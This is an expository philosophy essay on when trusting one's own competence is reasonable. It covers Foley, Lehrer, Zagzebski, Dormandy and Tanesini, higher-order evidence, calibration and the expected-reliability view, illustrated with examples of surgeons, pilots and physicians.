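# When it is reasonable to trust one's own competence

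## What it means to trust one's own competence

Self-trust is an agent's reliance on its own faculties, judgement or skill, with some confidence that they will work. People exercise it whenever they act on a memory, add up a bill in their heads or choose between two treatments, and nobody could check every ability before using it. Self-trust is studied in epistemology, which concerns knowledge and justified belief, and in the theory of agency, which concerns how agents form intentions and carry them out. The main question about it in both fields is when such reliance is reasonable. Answering that question requires first separating the several meanings people give to "self-trust" and "reasonable".

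### Having a competence, believing in it, relying on it

Imagine a heart surgeon eight months out of training who has a coronary bypass to perform on Thursday. The operation uses a graft to carry blood around a blocked artery. She must decide whether to operate alone or ask a senior colleague to stand beside her.

A competence is a disposition to succeed at a kind of task, in a given domain and under given conditions. Whether the surgeon has it depends on her hands, her knowledge and her judgement, and her belief that she has it may be wrong. Relying on her competence is an action, which she takes when she tells the colleague to go home.

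Having a skill, believing that one has it and relying on it are different things. A surgeon may have the skill and doubt it. She may rightly believe in her skill and still ask for a colleague because the hospital's rules require it. She may also rely on a skill she does not think she has. If a patient is dying in a remote hospital and nobody else can operate, she will operate even though she expects to fail. Dormandy describes a similar case in *Epistemic Self-Trust* (2020), in which someone fleeing an enemy crosses a rickety bridge because there is no other way out. That person relies on the bridge while perhaps giving it less than an even chance of holding.

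Dormandy's definition of reliance explains why this is possible. A relies on B for some outcome x when A "premises her actions on B's bringing about x" and A's interests suffer if B fails to do so. B may be a person or a thing, and A need not believe that B will deliver. A relies on B more when it is harder for her to get x another way. The surgeon relies on her own skill only a little when a senior colleague is in the next operating theatre, but almost completely when she is two hundred miles from help. Her confidence might be the same in both places, so how sure she is of her skill and how much she relies on it can vary independently.

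Self-trust is also relative to a domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust in other people as normally a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another to do a particular thing. Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, likewise analyses self-trust as a relation between an agent, her faculties and a domain or context. There is also a logical reason to keep self-trust local. As Carr points out in *Self-trust and self-confidence*, a person who distrusted all her judgements would have to distrust the judgement that she is untrustworthy, so her distrust would undermine itself. Doubt limited to one domain, such as one's stitching or memory for names, does not have this problem.

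Surgery shows how narrow a competence can be. For most of the operations covered by *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States*, patients died more often when their surgeon rarely performed that procedure, however busy the hospital was. Practice may not be the whole explanation, since better surgeons may also attract more patients. Where a surgeon operates matters too. Shroyer, Gioia and colleagues (2018), in *Single- Versus Multicenter Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes*, analysed 543,403 bypass operations in the United States and looked separately at the 668 surgeons who worked at more than one hospital. They divided deaths within thirty days by the number expected from the patients' own risks. The ratio was 1.01 at the hospital where these surgeons operated most and 1.17, or 17% more deaths than expected, at their second hospital.

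These were the same surgeons doing the same operation. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) found a similar pattern. A heart surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon did there each year, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere. Neither finding shows how much of the difference is due to the surgeon and how much to the theatre team or the nursing afterwards. That hardly matters to the surgeon deciding about Thursday, who needs to know whether she will succeed here, with this team. A fine record from another hospital is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

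Conditions can also shift from one patient to the next. Medical researchers call it "context specificity" when a clinician diagnoses two patients with identical signs and symptoms differently because of something else in the situation. Sutton, Collen and colleagues, in *Does management reasoning display context specificity*, give the example of a patient who speaks limited English.

### Relying on one's faculties, or trusting oneself

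On one common view, a self-trusting person trusts her faculties of memory, perception and reasoning. Dormandy finds this view in the work of Richard Foley, Linda Zagzebski, Edward Hinchman, Elizabeth Fricker and Tanesini, and quotes Zagzebski's remark that "Trusting myself in this sense is like trusting my car." A memory, like a car, can let someone down but cannot betray her. On this view, self-trust is only a kind of reliance. The view has the advantage of being undemanding, since young children plainly rely on their eyes and memories without having a theory of their own minds.

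Dormandy thinks that this leaves out the person. On the account she adopts, trust between people is reliance with two additions. First, the truster acts on the supposition that the other person will come through *because she cares* about the truster or the truster's need. Second, the truster has normative expectations of her, above all that she will do her best within reason. Expecting something *of* someone differs from expecting *that* it will happen. One can expect punctuality of a disorganised friend and still be quite sure that he will be late. Someone who accepts trust is in turn disposed to care and commits herself to meeting the expectations.

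Dormandy argues that all of this can hold within one person. The surgeon studies the scans the night before because she cares about her own need to get the operation right, and she expects this of herself. If she skips it, she may feel that she has let herself down. It would make no sense for her to feel let down by her retinas in this way. People can also rely on themselves without any of this, as in Dormandy's examples of a child who does the bare minimum of homework and a reluctant witness who speaks in court only because the law requires it.

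One reason to prefer the richer notion is that someone has to manage the pursuit of knowledge by deciding where to look, which evidence deserves weight, and whether to get glasses or read more widely. No single faculty does that. Dormandy observes that Foley and Zagzebski also rely on this managing agent when critics accuse them of permitting dogmatism. Foley asks for critical self-reflection and Zagzebski for conscientiousness, both of which are things a person does.

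Dormandy also argues that self-trust works better than bare self-reliance. A person who cares about her own need for knowledge, and holds herself to meeting it, tries harder. If she treats herself as trustworthy, she tends to live up to that picture of herself. Withholding trust from herself has the reverse effect because it signals distrust. The psychology behind these last two points comes mostly from dealings between people. Dormandy extends it by analogy to a person's relationship with herself, with some support from what coaches and therapists tell their clients. This is plausible, though it is an extrapolation, and she presents the claim as a strong tendency that particular situations can override. The claim is also about effort and motivation, which don't guarantee competence. A surgeon, for example, may care a great deal about coming through for herself and still not know enough anatomy.

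Tanesini's position is more complex than Dormandy's list suggests. She agrees that people rely on their faculties much as they rely on telescopes, but she thinks self-trust also involves confidence in one's will, which can be betrayed, and a tendency to feel certain. As a child, the poet Giacomo Leopardi reportedly asked his tutors to tie him to his chair because he doubted his staying power, though not his intellect. To show that feelings matter, Tanesini borrows Karen Jones's example of a traveller who keeps checking her bag for her passport, even though she remembers putting it there and believes her memory is reliable. Even if she forces herself to stop checking, she does not fully trust herself as long as the anxiety persists.

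Tanesini argues that trusting one's own competence must involve feelings. If someone could end an inquiry only by reasoning that the evidence was sufficient, she would then have to ask whether *that* reasoning was sufficient, and so on without end. At some point a sense of certainty has to end the inquiry. Jones (2012), in *The politics of intellectual self-trust*, likewise describes self-trust as a stance with both cognitive and affective elements, rather than just a disposition to rely on oneself or just a set of beliefs about one's reliability.

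On all these analyses, self-trust involves relying on one's own abilities, and most of the debate about reasonable self-trust requires only that reliance and some degree of confidence. Dormandy's additions matter most for questions about what a person owes herself.

### Four ways of assessing self-trust

Calling the surgeon's self-trust reasonable could mean that it is accurate, in that she is about as good as she thinks she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls trust in a trustworthy party "well-grounded". Dormandy, in *Intellectual Humility and Epistemic Trust*, calls such trust effective and takes trustworthiness to require both willingness and competence. She adds that a person can be unworthy of her own trust.

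Or the speaker could mean that it is justified, in the sense that the surgeon's evidence supports it. Accuracy and justification often go together, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose a boastful surgeon has thought himself brilliant at everything since childhood and has never looked at his results, but happens to be excellent at bypasses. His self-trust is accurate but unjustified. A careful novice, by contrast, reviews every case and asks for criticism, but her supervisor praises everyone and the hospital's records omit patients who die after a transfer elsewhere. Everything she can find out suggests that she is skilled, so her self-trust is justified even though her skill is poor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* draws the same contrast for belief in general: a true belief reached by faulty reasoning is not justified, whereas a person who understood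 Newtonian physics, and had every physicist's word for it, could justifiably believe it before Einstein showed that it was wrong.

Self-trust can also be useful, whether or not it is accurate or justified. A surgeon whose hands shake when she doubts herself may operate better with more confidence than her record supports. Overrating oneself can even help a person improve. Dormandy, comparing arrogant people with servile ones, notes that arrogant people at least expose their opinions to correction by acting on them, while servile people get little feedback because they distrust themselves. But self-trust that is useful to the person who has it may still harm others, since, as Carr remarks, it can strengthen the resolve of a murderer or a tyrant.

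Finally, an agent may be owed self-trust as a matter of respect. Dormandy describes a student who has prepared competently for an exam but has low self-esteem, and who has to learn to give himself the recognition he deserves. Similarly, if a surgeon has done the work but her colleagues talk over her at every case meeting, she wrongs herself by dropping her view merely because they are louder. This holds even when she is mistaken, and even if speaking up loses her a promotion. The novice with the flawed records also deserves a serious hearing for her judgement, but respect doesn't require her or anyone else to conclude that she operates well.

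### Confidence and the evidence for it

Philosophers borrow terms from the study of probability to say more exactly how confident an agent should be. A **credence** is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a tossed coin is equally likely to land heads or tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads.

**Reliability** is how often an agent's judgements of a given kind are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot flying at an altitude where thin air impairs reasoning, who works out whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Pilots who do such calculations at that height get them right half the time, so their reliability is 50%.

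**Calibration** is the match between confidence and success. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. Calibration is easily confused with reliability, but a doctor who gets nine diagnoses in ten right and never feels more than 60% sure is reliable and badly calibrated. A doctor who gets six in ten right and feels 60% sure is less reliable but better calibrated, and will know when to ask for a second opinion.

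Two kinds of evidence should change an agent's credence. **First-order evidence** bears directly on the question, as a patient's symptoms bear on what is wrong with her. **Higher-order evidence** bears on how well the agent is placed to judge the question. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) gives the standard example, in which a medical resident diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, and a nurse then tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. The news bears on his diagnosis only because it bears on his ability to judge, not on the patient's illness, so a rested colleague with the same chart could ignore it.

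Christensen distinguishes two ways a thinker can go wrong: reasoning perfectly from too little evidence, and reasoning badly from enough. An updated weather forecast helps with the first problem, and learning that one's own forecasts have always been too sunny helps with the second. Some information helps with both. In an example from *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a detective's assistant reports that the evidence points to the butler. The report is about what the evidence supports, but if the assistant would not have made it without believing the butler guilty, it is also some direct evidence of guilt.

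Christensen thinks the resident should lower his confidence until he has rechecked his reasoning. Other philosophers deny that news of this kind should change a conclusion that the symptoms in fact support. This is one of several disagreements among five accounts of reasonable self-trust. Foley, among others, holds that an agent may rely on its basic faculties without first proving them reliable. On the expected-reliability account, an agent's confidence should equal the average of the reliabilities it thinks it may have, weighted by how probable it thinks each is. On the steadfast view, someone who has in fact reasoned well may keep her confidence when doubts arise about her reasoning. Those who regard self-trust as a form of self-respect link it to an agent's sense of its own worth and standing, which other people's treatment can strengthen or weaken. On the most permissive account, confidence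 may exceed what the evidence supports when the extra confidence helps the agent succeed.

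## The view that self-trust needs no prior proof

Suppose a woman doubts her memory and decides to test it. She writes out twenty words, waits an hour, recites them and checks her answers against the paper. To learn anything from the result, she must trust her eyes to read the list, and she must even trust her memory, since she has to remember that this is the list she wrote. She could ask a friend to mark her answers, but then she would be relying on her hearing and on what she remembers about the friend's honesty. Whatever she does, she uses some faculty that she has not yet shown to be reliable.

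Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), argues that everyone is permanently in her position. The argument has four steps:

1. A person can defend her faculties only by observing, remembering or reasoning, so any defence of them uses some of them.
2. Anyone who gives such a defence therefore assumes part of what she set out to prove. In philosophers' terms, she begs the question.
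3. If rationality required a defence that did not beg the question, nobody would be rational in believing anything.
4. Some people are rational in what they believe, so rationality does not require such a defence.

A sceptic can refuse the last step and say that nobody is rational, and Foley has no proof to the contrary. Gelfert (2005), reviewing the book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, explains that Foley thinks people should admit that they cannot avoid sceptical worries, and that inquiry needs an "intellectual leap of faith" to get started. The argument for the leap is that refusing it is worse. Someone who waited for a proof would never begin to inquire, so she would never find out where her faculties are unreliable. And if nobody counted as rational, people could not use the word to distinguish a careful diagnosis from a wild guess, which is mostly what they want it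 for.

If the argument works, the lack of a proof is no objection to self-trust, but it doesn't follow that anyone's faculties are reliable or that people should trust them without limit.

In the first half of the twentieth century, most philosophers thought they did not need to trust their own faculties without proof. They accepted classical foundationalism, which Bertrand Russell, Rudolf Carnap and others defended. It holds that some beliefs are basic and certain, and that a careful thinker can use them to support all her other beliefs. Few philosophers accept it now. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, adds that even a foundationalist needs self-trust, because every basic belief comes from some faculty. When Descartes argued "I think, therefore I am", he relied on whatever faculty let him see that thinking requires existing.

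### Attempts to refute the sceptic

If someone could show that sceptical doubts make no sense, nobody would need to take anything on trust. Some philosophers have argued that the sceptic refutes herself because she uses reasoning to cast doubt on reasoning, and so must already think that reasoning works. Foley replies that she can assume only for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable, use them as rigorously as possible, and try to show that they produce evidence of their own unreliability, just as an auditor might use a company's own books to show that the books cannot be right. The sceptic may fail to find such evidence, but she doesn't contradict herself by looking for it.

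Other philosophers have argued that the nature of belief or reference rules out massive error. Donald Davidson held that, in the simplest cases, we must take a person's beliefs to be about whatever causes them. If cows regularly cause a certain belief in someone, then the belief is about cows, and so most of her simple beliefs about her surroundings will be true. Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can separate what our concepts contribute from what is "really" there, so the world cannot be quite unlike the one we believe in. Without trying to show that these theories are false, Foley points out that their defenders reach them by long and intricate arguments, which a sceptic can doubt as easily as any other reasoning. Using the theories to answer the sceptic would therefore beg the question.

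Descartes had the same difficulty. He claimed to have proved beyond doubt that God exists and would not let us be deceived about what we cannot doubt. But even if nobody could doubt the proof, people might be built so that they find some falsehoods impossible to doubt. Foley notes that Descartes sometimes seems to have seen this. In one set of replies to critics, Descartes asks why we should care if something we can never have reason to doubt appears false to God or an angel. This is close to the position of Foley, who also assesses beliefs from the believer's perspective.

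Many people would now appeal to evolution instead. Animals that misjudged cliffs and predators tended to leave fewer offspring, so natural selection should have given us faculties that work. Foley has qualms about this too, and the argument against Descartes and Davidson carries over. Biologists learned about natural selection by observing, remembering and reasoning, so the theory cannot give anyone an independent assurance that these faculties are sound. (Some philosophers think that our evolutionary origins are actually a reason for doubt, which is a separate matter.)

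### Surviving one's own criticism

In the book's second chapter, *Intellectual Self-Trust, Rational Belief, and Invulnerability to Self-Criticism*, Foley calls unquestioning faith in one's faculties naive and risky, given what people know about their own mistakes. His standard for rational belief starts from the goal of having accurate and comprehensive beliefs now. The goal includes comprehensiveness because someone who cared only about avoiding error could do so by believing almost nothing. Foley considers a belief rational if it could withstand the believer's own most severe criticism, judged by her deepest convictions and standards, and he calls such a belief invulnerable to self-criticism.

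The standard is less lenient than it sounds because, as Gelfert stresses, it concerns what would happen if the person did examine the belief. Refusing to think about an opinion does not make it invulnerable. A belief can fail because the person holds it with too little confidence, or because he would give it up if he considered the other things he believes. Being able to argue for a belief is not enough either, since a good debater can defend positions he does not hold. What matters is whether the person would go on believing it.

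Foley concludes from this that, roughly, trust in an opinion, faculty or method should be proportionate to one's confidence in it and to the "depth" of that confidence. Depth is, roughly, how well the confidence would hold up on reflection. Suppose a doctor is equally sure of the position of the heart and of a drug's correct dose, which a colleague mentioned this morning. If she stopped to think, she would notice that she might have misheard the dose, or that her colleague might have had children in mind. She would find no such reason to doubt the position of the heart. Her confidence about the dose is shallow, so she should trust it less and look up the dose.

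Foley's rule also explains how evidence of one's own errors can undermine self-trust without any outside authority. In Christensen's example, a medical resident learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. He presumably already believes that tired doctors make mistakes. When he applies that belief to himself, his confidence in his diagnosis no longer withstands his own criticism. Foley's *Self trust*, a later overview, compares disagreement with other people to evidence of the mistakes that people in general make, since both raise the question of how far to trust oneself.

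For Foley, a person's own standards determine whether her self-trust is rational, and he offers no list of methods that every rational being must use. People are generally rational to rely on perception and memory because most people happen to think these are reliable and would still think so after reflection. Gelfert calls this notion of rationality "perspectival", meaning that what is rational for someone to believe depends on who and where she is.

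### Lehrer's loop

Foley says that we may rely on our faculties without an argument, but Keith Lehrer thinks there is an argument for doing so. In *Self-Trust* (1997), Lehrer describes self-trust as the keystone of the system by which people evaluate their beliefs and desires. His argument concerns acceptance, which he distinguishes from belief. People have many beliefs they have never evaluated, but to accept something is to judge it worth holding, given the goal of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, repeats Lehrer's example of a racist juror who believes that a Black defendant is guilty but, after weighing the evidence, accepts that he is innocent.

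Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 6*, sets the argument out in steps. A cardiologist who accepts that her patient has a blocked artery could reason like this:

1. I am trustworthy in what I accept when I aim at the truth.
2. I accept that this artery is blocked.
3. So I am trustworthy in accepting that it is blocked.
4. If I am trustworthy in accepting it, it is reasonable for me to accept it.
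5. So it is reasonable for me to accept that the artery is blocked.

The opening premise covers everything she accepts, including the premise itself. She accepts that she is trustworthy, so by the same steps it is reasonable for her to accept that. Lehrer borrows a comparison from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, in which light reveals itself as well as the things it falls on. Lehrer admits that the reasoning is circular and that it would be improper to use it against a sceptic who has challenged the premise. He still considers the circle virtuous, because the premise is meant to explain why our acceptances are reasonable, and the explanation would be incomplete if it covered every acceptance except that of the premise itself.

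Mattey objects that a disposition to accept truths can explain why someone's particular judgements are good, but only the way she handles information can explain why she has the disposition. Similarly, salt dissolves in water because it is soluble, but we need the molecular structure of salt and water to explain why it is soluble. Mattey thinks the person would do better to defend her trustworthiness by her record of past successes. Lehrer allows this too, though the person can only consult that record by accepting further things.

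Engel poses a dilemma. If acceptance is a practical choice, like a lawyer's policy of treating a client as innocent in court, it gives no reason to think that what one accepts is true. If acceptance depends on evidence, a person who accepts her own trustworthiness must do so because she believes that she is reliable, and merely having that belief doesn't make it reasonable. David (1991), in *On the Roles of Trustworthiness and Acceptance*, had already called it "too bold" to claim that someone who trusts in her own trustworthiness has a reason for everything she accepts.

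These objections are strong. An astrologer could go through the same five steps about a horoscope. If the conclusion fails for him but not for the cardiologist, that must be because he is not trustworthy, and accepting that he is does not make him so. Lehrer's loop may describe how a reflective person's view of herself is coherent, but it adds little to the support she already gets from Foley's more cautious argument.

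### Zagzebski and conscientious reflection

Zagzebski starts from the claim that nearly everyone wants to find out how the world is and believes that this is possible. Even the sceptic wants the truth, or her scepticism would have no point. But nobody can check that her faculties as a whole lead to the truth without using those same faculties. To keep believing that she can reach the truth, she has to trust them. Zagzebski defines this trust as having the same confidence in one's faculties that one would have with non-circular proof of their reliability. It includes both assuming that they are reliable and relying on them.

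A person who trusts herself without prior proof still has many ways to discover that she is wrong, because she can check one faculty against another, or against the same faculty on a different occasion. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski gives the example of someone who seems to remember turning off the sprinklers, then hears them come on and gives up the memory. Such tests are circular when we consider all our faculties together, but Zagzebski thinks a circular test is better than none, since beliefs often fail it. We would be much worse off if our memories and perceptions routinely contradicted each other.

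When a clash is harder to settle, a person has to reflect. Zagzebski calls someone conscientious if she uses her faculties as well as she can to get the truth. Zagzebski holds that the only test of whether a belief fits the world is ultimately whether it survives conscientious reflection, now and in the future. On this view, self-trust comes before reasons, because a reason for a belief is just something that a conscientious person takes as a sign of its truth, and she has no ground for thinking the signs are any good unless she trusts herself.

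The starting trust can be selective. Zagzebski extends it to emotions, since many beliefs depend on them, though she acknowledges that emotions can be excessive. For example, a person may be too frightened of something that really is dangerous. By reflecting on how trusting various emotions has turned out, a person can learn to trust love or admiration, be wary of anger, and give no weight to jealousy.

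### The consistent fanatic

A fanatic could pass all of these tests, because they use the resources of the person being tested. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, a short magazine essay on Foley's book, quotes a passage in which Foley imagines people who think dreams are a better guide to the world than direct observation. One of them might be a healer who diagnoses the sick by dreaming about them and turns away anyone who offers to examine them. When a patient dies, she dreams the reason, and it is never that her dreams were wrong. She has spent weeks considering whether dreams mislead, and was reassured by what she dreamed.

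Few fanatics are this consistent. A real healer would look before crossing a road, and would have to explain why she trusts her eyes there but not at the bedside. Many people with extreme beliefs also avoid thinking about objections that would bother them, and their beliefs are already irrational by Foley's standard. Still, according to the passage, the dreamers' opinions might conceivably count as rational if they somehow fitted the dreamers' convictions and the dreamers would keep those convictions on reflection.

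Zagzebski's requirement of conscientiousness narrows the gap somewhat. Her critics described a father who cannot believe that his son has died in a war, despite overwhelming evidence, and who could restore harmony in his mind by giving up everything that conflicts with his hope. Zagzebski answers that he is not being conscientious. He is trying to keep his belief rather than find out whether it is true, and because his son will never come home, he would have to keep inventing reasons to dismiss sources he has always trusted. This is a good answer about the father, but the healer sincerely wants to know what is wrong with her patients and has never trusted the sources that contradict her. Zagzebski grants that prejudiced people often fail to notice their prejudice even when they reflect as carefully as they can, especially if the people around them share it. Her remedy is to take seriously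 how outsiders see us, which depends on her further argument that self-trust commits us to trusting others.

Lehrer could say that the healer is wrong about being trustworthy. Trustworthiness, in his sense, includes changing one's beliefs, and even one's methods, in response to experience and criticism, and she doesn't do that. But she believes she does, because she has changed her beliefs whenever she thought a dream showed they were wrong.

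### What Foley's reply costs

Foley's main reply is that rational belief and knowledge are different goods. Philosophers have often assumed that whatever makes a belief rational must also be what turns a true belief into knowledge. Foley traces how philosophers kept this assumption when theories of knowledge changed. Alvin Goldman argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if a highly reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can defend it. Supporters of this view then gave a similar account of justification, because they still assumed that justification turns true belief into knowledge.

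If we drop the assumption, we can still ask whether someone's beliefs come from reliable processes, which is a question about her relation to the world, and whether she has lived up to her own deepest standards in forming them. The healer doesn't know what is wrong with her patients, because dreams are not a reliable way to find out, but she may still be rational. Similarly, a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer, could be entirely rational and wrong about almost everything. Foley adds that a person can have serious intellectual faults, such as being fixed in her opinions, without being irrational. One such fault is arrogant self-trust, which Tanesini includes among the harmful forms of self-trust and contrasts with a healthy "confident optimism".

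Foley has good reason to want this separation, because it leaves room for the iconoclast, who rejects what everyone around her believes and may turn out to be right. If rationality required agreement with one's community, a doctor who recognized that a treatment was useless would be irrational until her colleagues agreed. But Foley protects her by judging her only by her own standards, and this also protects the healer.

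On Foley's account, it may be reasonable for the healer to trust her diagnoses, but that gives a sick man no reason to let her treat him. Nor can the healer learn from the account whether to carry on. The account also doesn't distinguish her from the careful novice surgeon whose hospital keeps misleading records. Both are badly mistaken about their skill, and the self-trust of both survives their own criticism. But the novice looked at results and asked for criticism, which would normally have exposed her weakness, while the healer relied on something that could not have exposed hers. To explain what the novice did better, we need a standard independent of either woman's outlook. Foley can use such a standard when he discusses knowledge, but he excludes it from his account of rationality.

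Foley's reply is a convincing defence of the healer against blame, because someone who has honestly applied her most demanding standards could hardly have done more. But it doesn't establish whether anyone, including the healer herself, should act on her judgement.

### From memory to diagnosis

The argument for starting from trust concerns faculties such as memory, perception and reasoning. A doctor might hope to extend it to her skill at diagnosis. She could argue that because she cannot prove her memory works without using her faculties, she should not have to prove that her diagnoses are good.

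Foley does not make this move when he discusses kinds of self-trust. *Self trust* distinguishes confidence in one's physical abilities, social skills, technical know-how or mathematics from the "most fundamental" kind, which is confidence in one's ability to gather information about the world and judge it accurately. The argument also depends on features that diagnosis lacks. Nobody can examine all her faculties without using some of them, but a doctor can check her diagnoses without making any more. She can wait for the biopsy, follow up her patients, or have a colleague read the same scans without seeing her notes. She uses her eyes and memory to do this, but she is not testing them, so if rationality requires her to check her diagnostic skill, she can do so.

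Zagzebski defends self-trust partly on the grounds that a person has nothing to rely on in place of her faculties as a whole. But she can do without a particular skill, at least for a while. A doctor who doubts her diagnosis, for example, can order a test or refer the patient.

The fairness of a sceptic's demand for proof may also depend on how general the ability is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* credits William Alston with the claim that we can defend our basic sources of belief only with arguments that rely on those sources. Zagzebski agrees but says she needs only the weaker claim that we cannot test all of these sources together without circularity. The weaker claim allows some checking even of memory, and far more of a skill like reading an X-ray.

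Lehrer's treatment of particular competences fits this view. Mattey illustrates it with a farmer who sees a sheep in a field. If a critic objects that the farmer can't tell sheep from other things, the farmer can answer that he grew up on a farm and has correctly identified thousands of sheep, without appealing to his general trustworthiness. If the critic suggests that the light is bad or that the farmer is too far away, he can answer that conditions are normal. But if the next field were full of lifelike robot sheep, his record would no longer be enough to answer the critic, because he earned it where there were no robots. Surgeons who operate at a second hospital face a milder version of this problem.

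A doctor still does not need a record before she makes her first diagnosis. She can begin with supervised cases and the modest confidence that her training supports. Foley's standard would also usually require her to check her results, because most doctors believe that skill shows in results, and a doctor who believes this cannot withstand her own criticism if she never checks them.

Self-trust is harder to assess when results are weak evidence of skill. Suppose a doctor specialises in a condition that no test detects and that usually goes away by itself. Her patients get better whether or not she was right, so if she counts each recovery as a success, she is relying almost entirely on her own judgment to check that judgment. She may be no better able to prove her skill than the woman with the list of words was to prove her memory. But unlike that woman, who could not have stopped using her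 memory, the doctor can avoid relying on her unproven skill by telling her patients that she isn't sure what they have.

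## The view that confidence should match expected reliability

If Foley is right, people may start by trusting their faculties. Once they learn something about how often they are right, they need to know how confident to be. One answer is that they should treat their judgements like readings from an instrument. If a thermometer shows the right temperature only 70% of the time, someone with nothing else to go on should be about 70% confident in its reading. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose diagnoses are right 70% of the time should be about 70% confident in her next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* credits this comparison to Roger White, Sherrilyn Roush, and Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz. Christensen and Adam Elga have defended closely related views.

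The standard example is a pilot flying to Hawaii at an altitude where pilots get their fuel calculations right only half the time. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on higher-order evidence, she knows that her gauges and maps support, to degree 0.99, either that she has enough fuel or that she doesn't. She concludes that she has enough, which is what the evidence supports, and then checks her altitude. She may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that leaves people feeling clear-headed.

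On the instrument view, the pilot's confidence should fall from 0.99 to about 0.5, even though her calculation was correct. About fifty of every hundred pilots in her position have made a mistake, and those fifty feel as sure as the rest. She cannot yet tell which group she is in.

This may seem strange, since her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. Ye (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, illustrates the puzzle with a detective who learns that a drug has made his judgments about murder cases about as reliable as a coin toss. The drug affected him, not the fingerprints, so he should not conclude that Jack's guilt no longer explains them. His total evidence therefore still seems to support Jack's guilt. But it also seems incoherent for him to believe that Jack is guilty while thinking that he reached that belief by something like a coin toss.

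Defenders of the instrument view can reply that the pilot's gauges don't show the answer directly, so she has to reason from them. Her conclusion is useful to her only as a sign of how much fuel there is, and the altimeter reading gives her reason to think that this sign is unreliable.

The view concerns reliability rather than rationality, and a person can be rational but unreliable. Ye describes a doctor who learns that a drug has made her likely to miss crucial symptoms. She may reason perfectly from the symptoms she does notice, so she has no reason to think she is irrational, but she should still be less confident in her diagnosis.

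### Why the pilot must set her own conclusion aside

The pilot might justify keeping her confidence by saying, "I may be short of oxygen, but the gauges show that I have enough fuel, and that is what I concluded. So my reasoning must be fine." A pilot who had botched the calculation could make the same argument with the same conviction, so neither pilot can use it to find out whether she is impaired.

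The independence principle rules this argument out. When someone has reason to doubt a piece of her reasoning, she must assess its reliability without relying on that reasoning. Without the principle, the instrument view would have almost no effect, because anyone could cite her own conclusion as proof that her judgment was working properly.

Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, tests the principle on a logic puzzle. A reliable source tells Alicia that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla or both of the twins, Layla and Lola, were born in May. Alicia correctly works out that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was, and is 0.99 confident of it. Then she learns that someone has slipped her a drug that distorts reasoning about birthdays. People on this drug who feel very sure of such a conclusion are wrong 30% of the time, and her own record with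 it is the same. Christensen thinks her confidence should fall to about 0.7. To reach that figure, she has to consider herself from the outside, as a drugged person who feels very sure, and ask how often such people are right.

It is difficult to say exactly what the pilot must set aside. Christensen argues that people should set aside only the direct support that the evidence gives to the conclusion, not the evidence itself. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. One knows that the other is bad at sums with 7s in them, and this bill has three 7s. He should be allowed to take that into account, but he couldn't if he had to ignore the figures on the bill. People may also use facts about their reasoning, such as its length or the kinds of steps it involved, as long as they don't assume that it was sound. The pilot, for example, may take into account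 that her calculation was very short. She may also use an oximeter reading that shows her blood oxygen is normal.

This version also allows a person to doubt some of her reasoning without doubting all of it. Christensen imagines a doctor, Freny, who uses a patient's blood test to rule out two diseases, one by a simple inference and the other by complex statistics. She learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only statistical thinking. She should stay confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease and become much less confident about the second, although both conclusions rest on the same test result.

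Thomas Kelly and others object that the principle makes people throw away good evidence. The pilot's gauges have not changed, and they do show that she has enough fuel. The loss of accuracy from ignoring them can be calculated. A common way to score a confident judgement is to square the gap between the confidence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so that lower scores are better. Suppose a hundred pilots all conclude that they have enough fuel, and fifty are right. If everyone stays at 0.99 confidence, the fifty who are right score 0.0001 and the fifty who are wrong score 0.9801, for an average of about 0.49. If everyone drops to 0.5, they all score 0.25. Dropping to 0.5 is much better for the group, but it makes the pilots who reasoned well less accurate.

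Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield have both pointed out that, for someone who reasons perfectly, responding to news of this kind predictably leads away from the truth. Schoenfield's explanation is that the best plan to *follow* may not be the best plan to *make*. A person who must leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10:00. "Believe what the gauges support" is the best plan for a pilot who will carry it out correctly, but a pilot who may be hypoxic can't count on doing so. This seems a good answer to the objection, because it explains why the pilot should accept the loss even though it is real.

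### Working out an expected reliability

People seldom know exactly how reliable they are, which is why the view uses a weighted average. Suppose a radiologist has taken an allergy pill from an unmarked bottle. If it was the non-drowsy kind, she will read 90% of scans correctly. If it was the other kind, she will read 60% correctly. She thinks the two are equally likely, so her expected reliability is:

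(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75

On the instrument view, she should be 75% confident in her reading of the next scan. A colleague who knows his reliability is exactly 75% should be equally confident, but she has more to gain from investigating her reliability. If she finds the packet, her confidence should move to 90% or 60%.

White uses "reliability" to mean a propensity to get things right, which can differ from a track record. Sliwa and Horowitz report in *Respecting All The Evidence* his point that, by chance, a good thermometer could give mostly wrong readings and a hopeless one could give accurate ones. A short run of successes is therefore only weak evidence of reliability.

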